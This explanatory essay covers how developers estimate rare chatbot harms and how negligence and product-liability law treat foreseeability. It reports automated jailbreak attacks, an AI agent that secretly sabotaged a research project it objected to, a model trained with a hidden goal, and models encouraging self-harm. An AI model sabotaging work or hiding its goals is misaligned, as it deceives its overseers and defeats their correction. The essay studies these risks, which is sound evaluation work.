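OpenAI says its simulation is limited to failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A slightly rarer harm could still occur almost 5,000 times a year in the example chatbot. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If the conversations are independent, such a simulation would contain no example about 90% of the time.

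The team also excluded users who had opted out of data collection, business customers, conversations with file attachments, and temporary chats. People might well prefer temporary chats for requests they want to hide. Because users' habits change, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rarer failures by replaying more of the riskier conversations and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the prompts for an extreme-value forecast from past usage. Either approach could estimate the rates of rarer failures than simple replay can, but both assume that new conversations will resemble old ones. People make new kinds of requests when a model gains a tool or feature, and attackers adapt their prompts to the model, so past traffic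 may contain nothing like the prompt that causes the harm.

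## What does red-teaming prove when it finds a failure, and when it does not?

Developers can also search deliberately for harmful prompts, which is called red-teaming. In manual red-teaming, people, including specialists in subjects such as chemistry, try to get the model to misbehave. In automated red-teaming, software writes prompts, a judge scores the answers, and the software uses the scores to write better prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes training a language model to write the prompts.

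Both approaches favour prompts that are likely to fail, so they do not sample from the input distribution. Eshra and colleagues point out that automated red-teaming finds extreme failures without estimating their probability. A successful attempt proves that the failure exists and that someone with similar skill and patience could produce it. The share of attempts that succeed does not measure the failure rate among ordinary users unless the tester can reweight the attempts to match ordinary use.

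### Turning a hit rate into a harm rate

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts on the example chatbot. In 8,000 of them the team disguises a dangerous request as fiction, and in the other 2,000 it asks plainly. Suppose the developer also knows how many real conversations of each kind take place in a year, and that all other conversations are harmless.

| Kind of request | Red-team attempts | Harmful answers | Real conversations a year | Expected harmful outputs a year |
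|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Plain | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) | 50,000 | 50 |

The red team succeeded in 4% of its attempts, about 400,000 times the population harm rate of one in 10 million. All but two of its successes came from disguised requests, which cause only half of the harm to users. If users disguised their requests 100 times as often, those requests would produce 5,000 harmful outputs a year, and the red team's results would not change.

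This calculation is importance sampling by category. It works only if the red team's prompts of each kind resemble users' prompts of that kind, which is doubtful because red-teamers word their prompts to cause failures. The estimate is also imprecise, since two hits in 2,000 attempts are compatible with anything from about 6 to 180 harmful outputs a year from plain requests. If an automated search produces a strange string of characters, the developer's logs will probably not contain it, so there is no frequency to use as a weight.

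Williams and colleagues tried to estimate real rates from adversarial results. For each type of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating earlier GPT-5 models' results on Challenging Prompts to their rates in real use, with both on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Deployment simulation gave a better estimate in six of the nine categories. The comparison is small, and the lines were fitted to only a few earlier models.

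### Checking and repeating a hit

Automated searches find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched for answers that encouraged self-harm, and their first judge wrongly counted advice to apply ice to the skin. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary answers can therefore be much too low for answers that a search has selected. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the answers the search found, and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

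They then sampled many more answers to the successful prompts. Their catalogue contains over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, and many of the prompts look ordinary. One model answered a request for a ritual to seal a friendship with instructions for self-harm. Some of the behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others nearly every time. These per-prompt harm probabilities are much more informative than finding a single failure, but a developer would still need to know how many people send such prompts.

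Transluce, the research lab behind the catalogue, has also published a lower bound for prompts like these, called the propensity bound. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, it limits from below how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a stated criterion. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the quantity to average:

λ · S(x, y) + ln P(y) − ln Q(y), with y drawn from Q

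S is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, and λ sets its weight. P and Q are the model and the proposal distribution, as in importance sampling. The average is a lower bound because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. In the simplest case, where every answer from the proposal is harmful,

ln p(x) ≥ the average of ln[ P(y) / Q(y) ]

If that average is −9.2, the prompt's harm probability is at least about one in 10,000. The bound is useful in a search because it can improve before the model itself has given any harmful answer. Transluce's agents used the bound to find ordinary-seeming prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm. But the bound applies to one prompt at a time. A lower bound on the population harm rate would also require a lower bound on how often people send such prompts, which the method doesn't provide.

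### Measuring frequency in generated scenarios

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures how often and how severely a model shows a behaviour the researcher has chosen. An AI agent studies a description of the behaviour and invents scenarios likely to bring it out. An agent then plays the user and simulates any tools until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The published results cover 16 models and four behaviours, including sabotage and the encouragement of delusions.

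An elicitation rate of 20% means the behaviour appeared in a fifth of the conversations in which an agent was trying to produce it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know the true prevalence of a behaviour, so they couldn't check the rates directly. Instead, they instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and tested whether Bloom could tell them from the normal versions. Bloom succeeded for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often as the instructed one.

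The rates also depend on which model conducts the conversations. For one of the odd behaviours, steadily rising cheerfulness, the instructed and normal models differed by about 6 points when most models played the user but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did. *BLOOM-WILT* reports that a better search method raised one small Qwen model's average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%. Bloom is therefore better suited to comparing models under identical settings than to predicting how many users will see a behaviour.

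### What a failed search rules out

Red-teaming prompts aren't drawn at random from users' traffic, so when a search finds nothing, the rule of three applies only to further attempts of the same kind. The value of that result as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. One way to measure this is to plant a flaw and see how often searchers find it.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes such a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. An AI investigator uncovered the goal in 13% of its attempts. When many investigators worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that another model has a similar hidden goal, and the investigators never report a goal that isn't there. A failed search by one investigator would lower that chance only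 to 47%, and a failed search by the group would lower it only to 37%.

A search can also find a prompt that can trigger the failure but miss the failure because it samples too few answers. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran five automated attacks on four small open models, using 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which one of these attacks succeeded after 250 rounds of editing the prompt.

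| Model | 1 answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 2% | 11% |

With one answer per request, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1, but with 50 it looks less safe. As in the repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, some of the increase could come from harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged. Beyer and colleagues also found that only one of the five attacks consistently improved its prompts as it ran, though another did so to a lesser extent. The improved prompts mainly reduced refusals and didn't make the remaining answers more harmful. Much of an automated attack's apparent success may therefore come from trying many times.

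Red-teaming can also miss a failure in one model because the search was designed around another. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, built a scenario in which an AI agent objects to a research project it is working on. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in 20 runs each. For any one of those ten, zero in 20 is still compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 14% in this scenario. The researchers had also refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate for a model may mean only that they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to make it misbehave.

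Searchers also miss harms they haven't thought of. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) widened the search in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* by looking for categories of ordinary questions that lead to bad answers. They trained one model to propose categories and another to write realistic questions in each, using public collections of real queries. Questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list, a combination that a team testing only in English would have missed.

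With the same number of questions, the search found worse categories than random sampling did in every setting tested. Categories are also easier to connect to real use than single prompts, because a developer can count how many past conversations fall into each. But the search covered only violations of 12 written principles, such as not being racist and not encouraging illegal behaviour, so it could miss a harm outside them.

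### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

A developer can try to fix each type of failure that a red team finds, but types that nobody has found will remain. The Good–Turing estimate uses the failures found so far to estimate the probability that the next attempt will reveal a new type:

M = f1 / N

N is the number of attempts, and f1 is the number of failure types that appeared exactly once. If the attempts were reordered, the last one would reveal a new type only if no other attempt had produced that type, which is true of exactly f1 of the N attempts. If the attempts are independent and come from the same source, the next one therefore has about an f1/N chance of revealing a new type.

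Suppose 20 types of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 attempts. Then about 0.2% of further attempts, or one in 500, should reveal a new type. This estimate applies only to attempts of the same kind, not to new attack methods or ordinary use. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not really, because red-teamers build on what has already worked.

The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

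1/N + 2.42 · √( ln(4/γ) / N )

For 10,000 attempts and 95% confidence, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 5 percentage points, or 25 times the estimate. The actual error will often be much smaller, because the guarantee covers every possible distribution of failures. But guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 percentage points would take about 26 million attempts.

The result also depends on what counts as a type. Given the same answers, a team that lists errors about each medicine separately will probably report more types seen once than a team that groups them all together. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities into 78 finer categories left a larger share of situations with too few examples. The paper tests its method, which extends Good–Turing, on the sensor data and hospital records,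 but not on language models.

*STADS* (2018) applied the estimate to software testing, where a tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and records new behaviour, such as a new path through the code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has caused an error, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because an error would itself be new behaviour. A red team that records only failures doesn't get this bound, because if it finds none, f1 and the estimate are both zero, whatever the true risk.

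A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new types will appear in a longer search. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that it works well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable beyond that. The results of 10,000 attempts could therefore support a forecast for the next 10,000, but not for the next billion.

Nobody appears to have validated Good–Turing on red-team attempts. The closest test on language models is in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026). They took about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, had GPT-5.6 Sol describe the failures, and grouped these into 538 types. They then treated the sessions as the whole population and drew from them at random, which let them calculate the true probability of an unseen type and compare it with the estimates.

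They also addressed a problem with ordinary confidence bounds, which can fail if testers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. Their method works like a bet against the claim that the chance of a new type is at least u. The stake starts at 1, and each session multiplies it by

1 + λ(u − z)

where z is 1 if the session reveals a new type and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With u = 0.1 and λ = 1, an uneventful session raises the stake by 10%, and a new type cuts it by 90%. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so testers can reject the claim when it does, however often they have looked. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

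The resulting bounds were tighter than standard Good–Turing bounds, even one that is valid for only a single check. It still took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new failure type was below 10%. When a cheaper judge did most of the labelling, reliable labels fell to 896, but sessions rose to 8,943.

These were random draws from a fixed collection of sessions, up to a fifth of which contained a failure, so the test provides little evidence about very rare harms. Li and colleagues weight each new failure, as in importance sampling over prompts, to extend the method to test tasks that differ from users' tasks. The weights must be known and stay within a fixed limit. A developer can meet both conditions by choosing test tasks at random with known probabilities, but a red team that improvises its prompts cannot.

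## When does negligence law call a harm foreseeable?

To win a negligence case in the United States, an injured person has to prove five things: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and an injury. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that courts consider foreseeability in three of them, and the question is different each time:

| Element | What has to be foreseeable | Who normally decides |
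|---|---|---|
| Duty | Harm from this sort of conduct, or to this sort of person (states differ) | Judge |
| Breach | A risk likely or severe enough to call for precautions that the defendant did not take | Jury |
| Proximate cause | The general kind of harm that this plaintiff suffered | Jury |

A judge can still decide breach or proximate cause without the jury if reasonable jurors could not disagree about the answer. Someone hurt by one of the example chatbot's 100 harmful outputs a year could therefore succeed on one element and fail on another with the same evidence.

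England and Australia use much the same elements, although lawyers there say "remoteness" for most of what Americans call proximate cause. Judges in both countries now usually decide the whole case and publish their reasons, which is partly why so much of the detailed reasoning about very small risks comes from outside the United States. Juries used to decide negligence in most of Australia, and they gave no reasons, as Chief Justice Gleeson pointed out in the High Court of Australia's *Roads and Traffic Authority of NSW v Dederer* (2007).

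### Duty and the exploding package

In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court, used foreseeability to widen the duty of care. He held that a car manufacturer could owe a duty to people other than its immediate customer, because a badly made car would foreseeably injure them.

Twelve years later, Cardozo used foreseeability to narrow the duty in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), decided by the New York Court of Appeals. A man carrying a small package jumped aboard a moving train. One guard reached out to help him in, another pushed him from behind, and the package fell on the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over scales many feet away on the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf.

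Palsgraf won before a jury, but the New York Court of Appeals, in an opinion by Cardozo, held that the railroad had owed her no duty because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing where she was. When she asked the court to reconsider, it replied that even if she had stood somewhat nearer, nobody would have expected the package to injure her, since nobody knew that it contained explosives. Judge Andrews, dissenting, argued that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that the foreseeability of her injury was a matter of proximate cause, which a jury should decide.

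The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, is closer to Andrews. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. Courts should make exceptions only for whole classes of cases, on grounds of principle or policy. In a comment to the section, the Institute advises judges not to use foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists, because foreseeability depends on the facts of each case and is therefore a question for the jury. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have stopped using foreseeability to decide duty, and courts in Kentucky did the same in 2013 and in New Mexico in 2014.

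Most states have kept foreseeability as part of deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. In a 2011 article, the legal scholar W. Jonathan Cardi reviewed case law from every US jurisdiction and found foreseeability "nearly ubiquitous" in decisions about duty. He also found the courts disagreed about what has to be foreseeable. In nearly equal shares, they emphasised the harm, the harm to this plaintiff, the risk, or foreseeability in general. Most examined the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others asked whether the conduct had created a class of risk that included the injury, though they often examined the particulars anyway. Only a few consistently considered just the general category. Abungu reports that little has changed since.

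These differences could decide a chatbot case before anyone looks at a harm rate, because a developer can foresee a class of harmful outputs much more easily than the specific output that hurt the plaintiff.

### Breach and the Hand formula

Section 3 of the Restatement defines negligence as a failure to take reasonable care and lists three main factors for judging it: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would reduce the risk.

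Judge Learned Hand had put the same factors into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank. Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody aboard. He wrote P for the probability that a barge will break away, L for the gravity of the resulting injury, and B for the burden of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

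B < P · L

The wartime harbor was crowded and tugs were constantly moving the barges, so Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Under this rule, no value of P separates careful from careless conduct. The rule can require a precaution against a risk of one in 10 million if the harm is grave enough or the precaution cheap enough, yet may require none against a risk of one in 100 if the harm is slight and preventing it would be ruinously expensive.

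P is the likelihood of harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have seen beforehand, not the harm's true frequency. A developer could therefore be careful and still misjudge a harm rate, or be careless and get lucky. Abungu repeats Cardi's example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. The same would be true of two developers who took the same foreseeable risk, even if only one of their chatbots hurt anybody.

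Two years after *Carroll Towing*, Hand wrote that the burden of care was the only one of the three factors that anyone could ever estimate quantitatively, and that often even this was impossible. Measured harm rates would help estimate another factor, the probability of harm. But American juries are usually told to consider what a reasonable person would do, not to apply Hand's formula, so they need not give such a measurement any particular weight.

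### Six cricket balls in 38 years

On 9 August 1947, a batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club in England hit a ball out of the ground, and it struck Bessie Stone on the road outside her house. She sued the club, and the case, *Bolton v Stone* (1951), reached the House of Lords.

The club had played there since about 1864, and the road dated from 1910. The fence was about 78 yards from the batsman, and its top was about 17 feet above the pitch. The ball went over it and hit Stone, who was just under 100 yards from the batsman. Two people who had belonged to the club for more than 30 years agreed that the hit was quite exceptional for that ground. Lord Porter thought the evidence proved that balls had been hit into the road about six times in 38 years. A neighbour who lived closer to the pitch remembered five or six balls reaching his house or yard in the last few years, but he was vague about the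 number.

The trial judge decided for the club, the Court of Appeal for Stone, and the House of Lords for the club again. Everyone accepted that the club knew a ball could leave the ground, but Lord Porter said that injury also had to be probable enough for a reasonable man to anticipate it. Otherwise, he reasoned, nobody could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car.

His distinction applies quite directly to chatbots. A harmful output is like a ball crossing the fence, and a forecast of 100 such outputs a year does not estimate the chance that any of them will injure somebody.

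The way the judges counted also matters. Lord Porter counted hits over a period of years, not the share of all balls bowled, which would have looked far smaller. Counted the same way, the example chatbot's harmful outputs are more than 600 times as frequent as the hits into Beckenham Road, although each has a probability of only one in 10 million.

Lord Reid agreed that the club should win, but he did not think the difficulty of preventing such accidents should count in its favor. He thought that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. This is stricter than Hand's rule, which can excuse someone for creating even a substantial risk if preventing it would be expensive enough.

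*Bolton v Stone* may be a weaker precedent for small risks than its fame suggests. According to *Six and out?*, a history of the case, the club was unusual in having no liability insurance, and the Lords placed great importance on cricket. No other cricket club has escaped liability in a reported case of this kind.

### Oil that could burn, but probably wouldn't

In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because someone left a valve open. Sparks from welding ignited cotton debris floating in the oil, and the fire damaged a wharf and several boats. The wharf's owner sued but lost in 1961 because the Privy Council accepted a finding that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

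Shipowners then sued over the same fire and won. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the evidence was that a ship's engineer would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. The evidence differed from that in the first case because the parties had different reasons for what they tried to prove. The wharf owner's workers had been doing the welding, so if the wharf owner had argued that the ship's engineer should have foreseen a fire, the defendants could have replied that its own manager should have foreseen one too. Under the law of the time, this would have defeated the claim. A court's finding on foreseeability therefore depends partly on the evidence the parties choose to bring.

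In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, Lord Reid explained that *Bolton v Stone* had not made it acceptable to ignore every small risk. A reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's crew had no such reason. Lord Reid observed that discharging the oil was an offence and a financial loss, so a ship's engineer who thought about it would have had no reason to let it continue and would have stopped the leak.

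The open valve is probably most like a dangerous prompt that a developer has already found and could block with almost no expense or loss of usefulness. A small probability of harm spread evenly across all prompts is more like the cricket ground, because removing that risk might require making the model much less useful or withdrawing it.

### Risks that are not "far-fetched or fanciful"

Australian courts set a very low threshold for foreseeability itself. In *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), an inexperienced water-skier fell in shallow water on a lake and became quadriplegic. He had taken signs reading "deep water" to mean that the water in front of them was deep. A jury found for him against the local council, and the High Court of Australia upheld the verdict by four to one.

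In *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt*, Justice Mason divided the question of breach into two. The court first asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk of injury to the plaintiff or a class of people that includes the plaintiff. Even an extremely unlikely injury can be foreseeable, as long as the risk is not "far-fetched or fanciful". The court then asks what a reasonable person would have done about the risk, given its size and probability, the expense and inconvenience of a precaution, and the defendant's other responsibilities.

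Lord Porter had treated a low probability of injury as a reason to say that a reasonable man would not anticipate it. Mason moved nearly all of the argument about probability to the second stage. So a developer who told an Australian court that its model's harm rate was only one in 10 million would probably be admitting that the risk was foreseeable, and would have to defend its precautions instead. New South Wales has since raised the threshold a little by requiring, in its Civil Liability Act 2002, that the risk also be "not insignificant".

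### The kind of harm and the way it happened

Section 29 of the Restatement limits a negligent defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct negligent. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was negligent because the gun might go off, so he is not liable for the broken toe. In a case that Abungu cites, a Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk".

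Two accidents, one in Scotland and one in England, show how fine the distinctions between kinds of harm can be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open in a street, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps nearby. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was burned. *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 article in the *Sydney Law Review*, records that both sides accepted that some burns were foreseeable and that an explosion was not.

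The House of Lords decided for the boy. In the judgment on BAILII, Lord Reid accepted the experts' view that the explosion was too unlikely for anyone to foresee. But the lamp was a known source of danger, and it did not matter that it had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

Later that year, the England and Wales Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) the other way. A factory hardened metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Somebody accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned the people nearby, including Doughty.

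Doughty's lawyer argued that workers already knew a falling object could splash them, so burns from escaping liquid were foreseeable, as burns from the lamp had been in *Hughes*. The judges disagreed. A splash would have travelled about a foot and happened at once, whereas the eruption came from a chemical change that nobody had suspected. Lord Pearce thought it unrealistic to call the accident a variant of splashing.

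The two decisions are hard to reconcile if the court defines the relevant harm as burns, but less so if it asks whether the source of danger was known. Everyone knew that a paraffin lamp could burn a child, while manufacturers in England and the United States had used these covers for over 20 years and thought them safe.

*Doughty* also shows that a harm can be highly probable and still unforeseeable. Experiments after the accident established that such a cover always caused an eruption when the liquid was hotter than 500 degrees. The harm was certain once the cover went in, but the court still held it unforeseeable. The trial judge had found that the factory was not to blame for its ignorance. If a prompt almost always produced a harmful output but nobody had yet found it, the harm could likewise be unforeseeable, unless the developer had constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable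 inquiry would have revealed the danger.

A developer who knows that its model occasionally encourages self-harm would therefore gain little by proving that nobody could have predicted the exact words or the odd conversation that led to them, just as it made little difference that the lamp behaved unpredictably. The developer would have a better defence if the model had caused a kind of injury that nobody had connected with chatbots before.

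American courts are less consistent about strange sequences of events. Abungu lists an unexpected chain of events as one reason a claim can fail at proximate cause, along with an unforeseeable type of injury and a victim outside the foreseeable zone of risk. But courts have held harm foreseeable even after very strange chains of events. In one case, a collision with a train sent a railway engine round a circular track and into the same train again, injuring a passenger. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

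### When somebody else acts last

Text usually injures someone only when a reader acts on it, either against another person or against himself. Under the Restatement, a defendant's conduct can be negligent because it invites another person's misconduct. That misconduct doesn't end liability if it was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct negligent.

Two California Supreme Court decisions show that a court may be much more willing to treat carelessness as foreseeable than crime. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced to find him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court upheld a verdict against the station because the contest encouraged this kind of reckless driving.

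In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), a man deliberately drove through a day-care center's fence and killed two children. The parents argued that the center should have foreseen a car coming through the fence. The court instead asked whether a criminal attack was foreseeable, and held that the center had no duty to guard against one because no similar crime had happened there.

A chatbot developer would probably prefer the *Wiener* description if a user committed a crime with the model's help. An injured person could answer that criminals visibly try to misuse chatbots every day, and that a developer who runs red-team tests for such misuse has evidently thought of it.

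Australian courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's actions. In *Dederer*, Justice Gummow quoted earlier High Court of Australia judgments that described a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm to others as an intolerable burden. The common law requires people to take reasonable care not to cause injury, which is different from a duty to stop others from causing it. However, a developer whose model wrote the instructions for a crime could not easily claim to be a mere bystander.

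If the injured person was also careless, most American states reduce the damages instead of rejecting the claim. Claims over a suicide are harder to win because many courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. There are exceptions, such as when the defendant had custody of the person or a special duty to protect them.

Australian judges have written at length about users' own acts because so many people have sued after diving into shallow water. In *Nagle v Rottnest Island Authority* (1993), a man became quadriplegic when he dived into a swimming hole and hit a submerged rock. The authority knew that visitors dived there but had put up no warning sign, and the High Court held it liable. The diver lost in *Vairy v Wyong Shire Council* (2005), even though a young man had suffered a similar injury at the same rock platform 15 years earlier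 and, according to a related High Court judgment, a beach inspector had recommended a sign that the council never put up. The earlier accident made the risk hard to deny, but it did not settle what the council should have done about it.

Philip Dederer was 14 when he dived from a road bridge whose railing stood about nine metres above the water and hit the bed of the estuary. Signs prohibited diving, and he admitted he had understood them. Young people had been jumping from the bridge for years, and nobody had reported an injury in the 39 years before his. The lower courts held the roads authority liable, partly because it knew people were ignoring the signs. The High Court reversed them by three votes to two. Justice Gummow wrote that the lower courts had confused a failure to prevent the dangerous conduct with a failure to take reasonable care. A reasonable warning can still fail, and by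 the same reasoning, one harmful answer that gets past a model's safeguards would not show that the safeguards were unreasonable.

The 39 years resemble a model test that found no harmful outputs but used the wrong prompts. In the lower court, Justice Handley had called them "eloquent testimony" that jumping from the bridge was not unsafe. But he also distinguished jumping from diving, and Dederer had dived headfirst, so safe jumps, however many, are weak evidence about the risk he took.

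## When is a risk knowable if nobody ran the test?

A developer has actual knowledge of a risk if its staff know about it, and constructive knowledge if they would have learned of it through reasonable inquiry. Constructive knowledge matters a lot for rare harmful outputs, because the tests that could reveal such outputs are mostly new, and a developer can easily skip them.

### Invisible cracks

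On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at the same English hospital, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetic came in glass ampoules, which the hospital kept in phenol, a disinfectant. Dr Graham, the anaesthetist, had looked for cracks before using each ampoule, but phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see.

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the English Court of Appeal held that an anaesthetist had not been negligent when two patients were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The glass ampoules of anaesthetic had been stored in phenol, which was thought to have seeped in through invisible cracks. Competent anaesthetists did not generally know of this danger in 1947, and British doctors first learned about it from a book published in 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles",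 although he thought that a hospital which continued the practice after the book's warning would be negligent.

Adding a deep dye to the phenol would have cost almost nothing, and Graham would then have seen that it had leaked. Some other hospitals and the anaesthetic's manufacturer already used dye, but Graham had never heard of the idea. Lord Justice Somervell thought it would be wrong to infer negligence only from what some other hospitals did. By the same reasoning, a safety test does not become compulsory for every developer just because a few laboratories use it.

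### What a manufacturer has to find out

American courts expect more of a manufacturer than the English court expected of a visiting anaesthetist. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestosis and cancer sued companies that made asbestos products. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their field, keep up with research, and test their products more thoroughly the greater the danger. A developer would therefore struggle to defend itself by showing that its staff had not read the published work on rare outputs.

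The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) distinguishes three kinds of defect in section 2:

| Defect | What makes the product defective | Must the risk be foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | It departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care | No |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Yes |
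| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | Yes |

Under a comment to the section, sellers must do reasonable testing before they market a product, and the law treats them as knowing what that testing would have revealed, even if they never did it. The injured person must still show that the test was reasonable to expect and would have revealed the risk.

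An injured user might try to avoid having to prove foreseeability by calling a harmful answer a manufacturing defect, since the developer never intended it. The developer could reply that the model was exactly the one it had designed, so any fault lies in the design and the user must show that the risk was foreseeable. American courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product. But Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a May 2025 order in which a federal court in Florida let design-defect claims proceed against a chatbot app.

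### Liability for the unknowable

Product liability is often called strict, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The rulings in two asbestos cases differ on whether it extends to dangers nobody could have known about.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been undiscoverable when they sold their products. It reasoned that what science can discover depends partly on how much manufacturers spend on safety research, and that making them pay for the harms they fail to discover gives them a reason to spend more. The court also doubted that a jury could reliably decide what scientists might have discovered decades earlier.

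In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific and medical knowledge generally accepted at the time. Without that limit, the court reasoned, the manufacturer would become an insurer of everyone who used its products.

*Anderson* is still stricter than negligence. A company whose own tests contradict the prevailing scientific view might reasonably decide not to warn, and so avoid a finding of negligence. Under strict liability, those tests would not excuse the failure to warn. This could matter to a developer whose own importance sampling gave a very low estimate for a harm that outside researchers had repeatedly found.

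Most American courts now follow something like the Californian rule. New Jersey itself confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances in 1984, but required manufacturers to prove that the relevant knowledge had been unavailable. For rare outputs, the burden of proof could decide the case, because proving that a test would have found nothing may be as hard as proving that it would have found something.

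### The European defence

The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Under Article 7(e), a producer could avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went into circulation. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

Britain's version of the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into negligence. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint, partly because no British court had yet interpreted the provision in a way that conflicted with the directive. The court also explained that the standard is the most advanced knowledge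 in any field, whatever the practice in the producer's own industry, and that the producer is presumed to have this knowledge if it was accessible. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the court's Advocate General had described research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European producer could not be expected to find.

The European test is much more demanding than the standard in *Roe*. Analytical chemists already knew about deep dye, so under the European test a producer could not defend itself by showing that anaesthetists had never heard of it. The main papers on estimating rare outputs are clearly accessible, since they are free to read online and in English, but an unpublished method used inside a rival laboratory probably is not.

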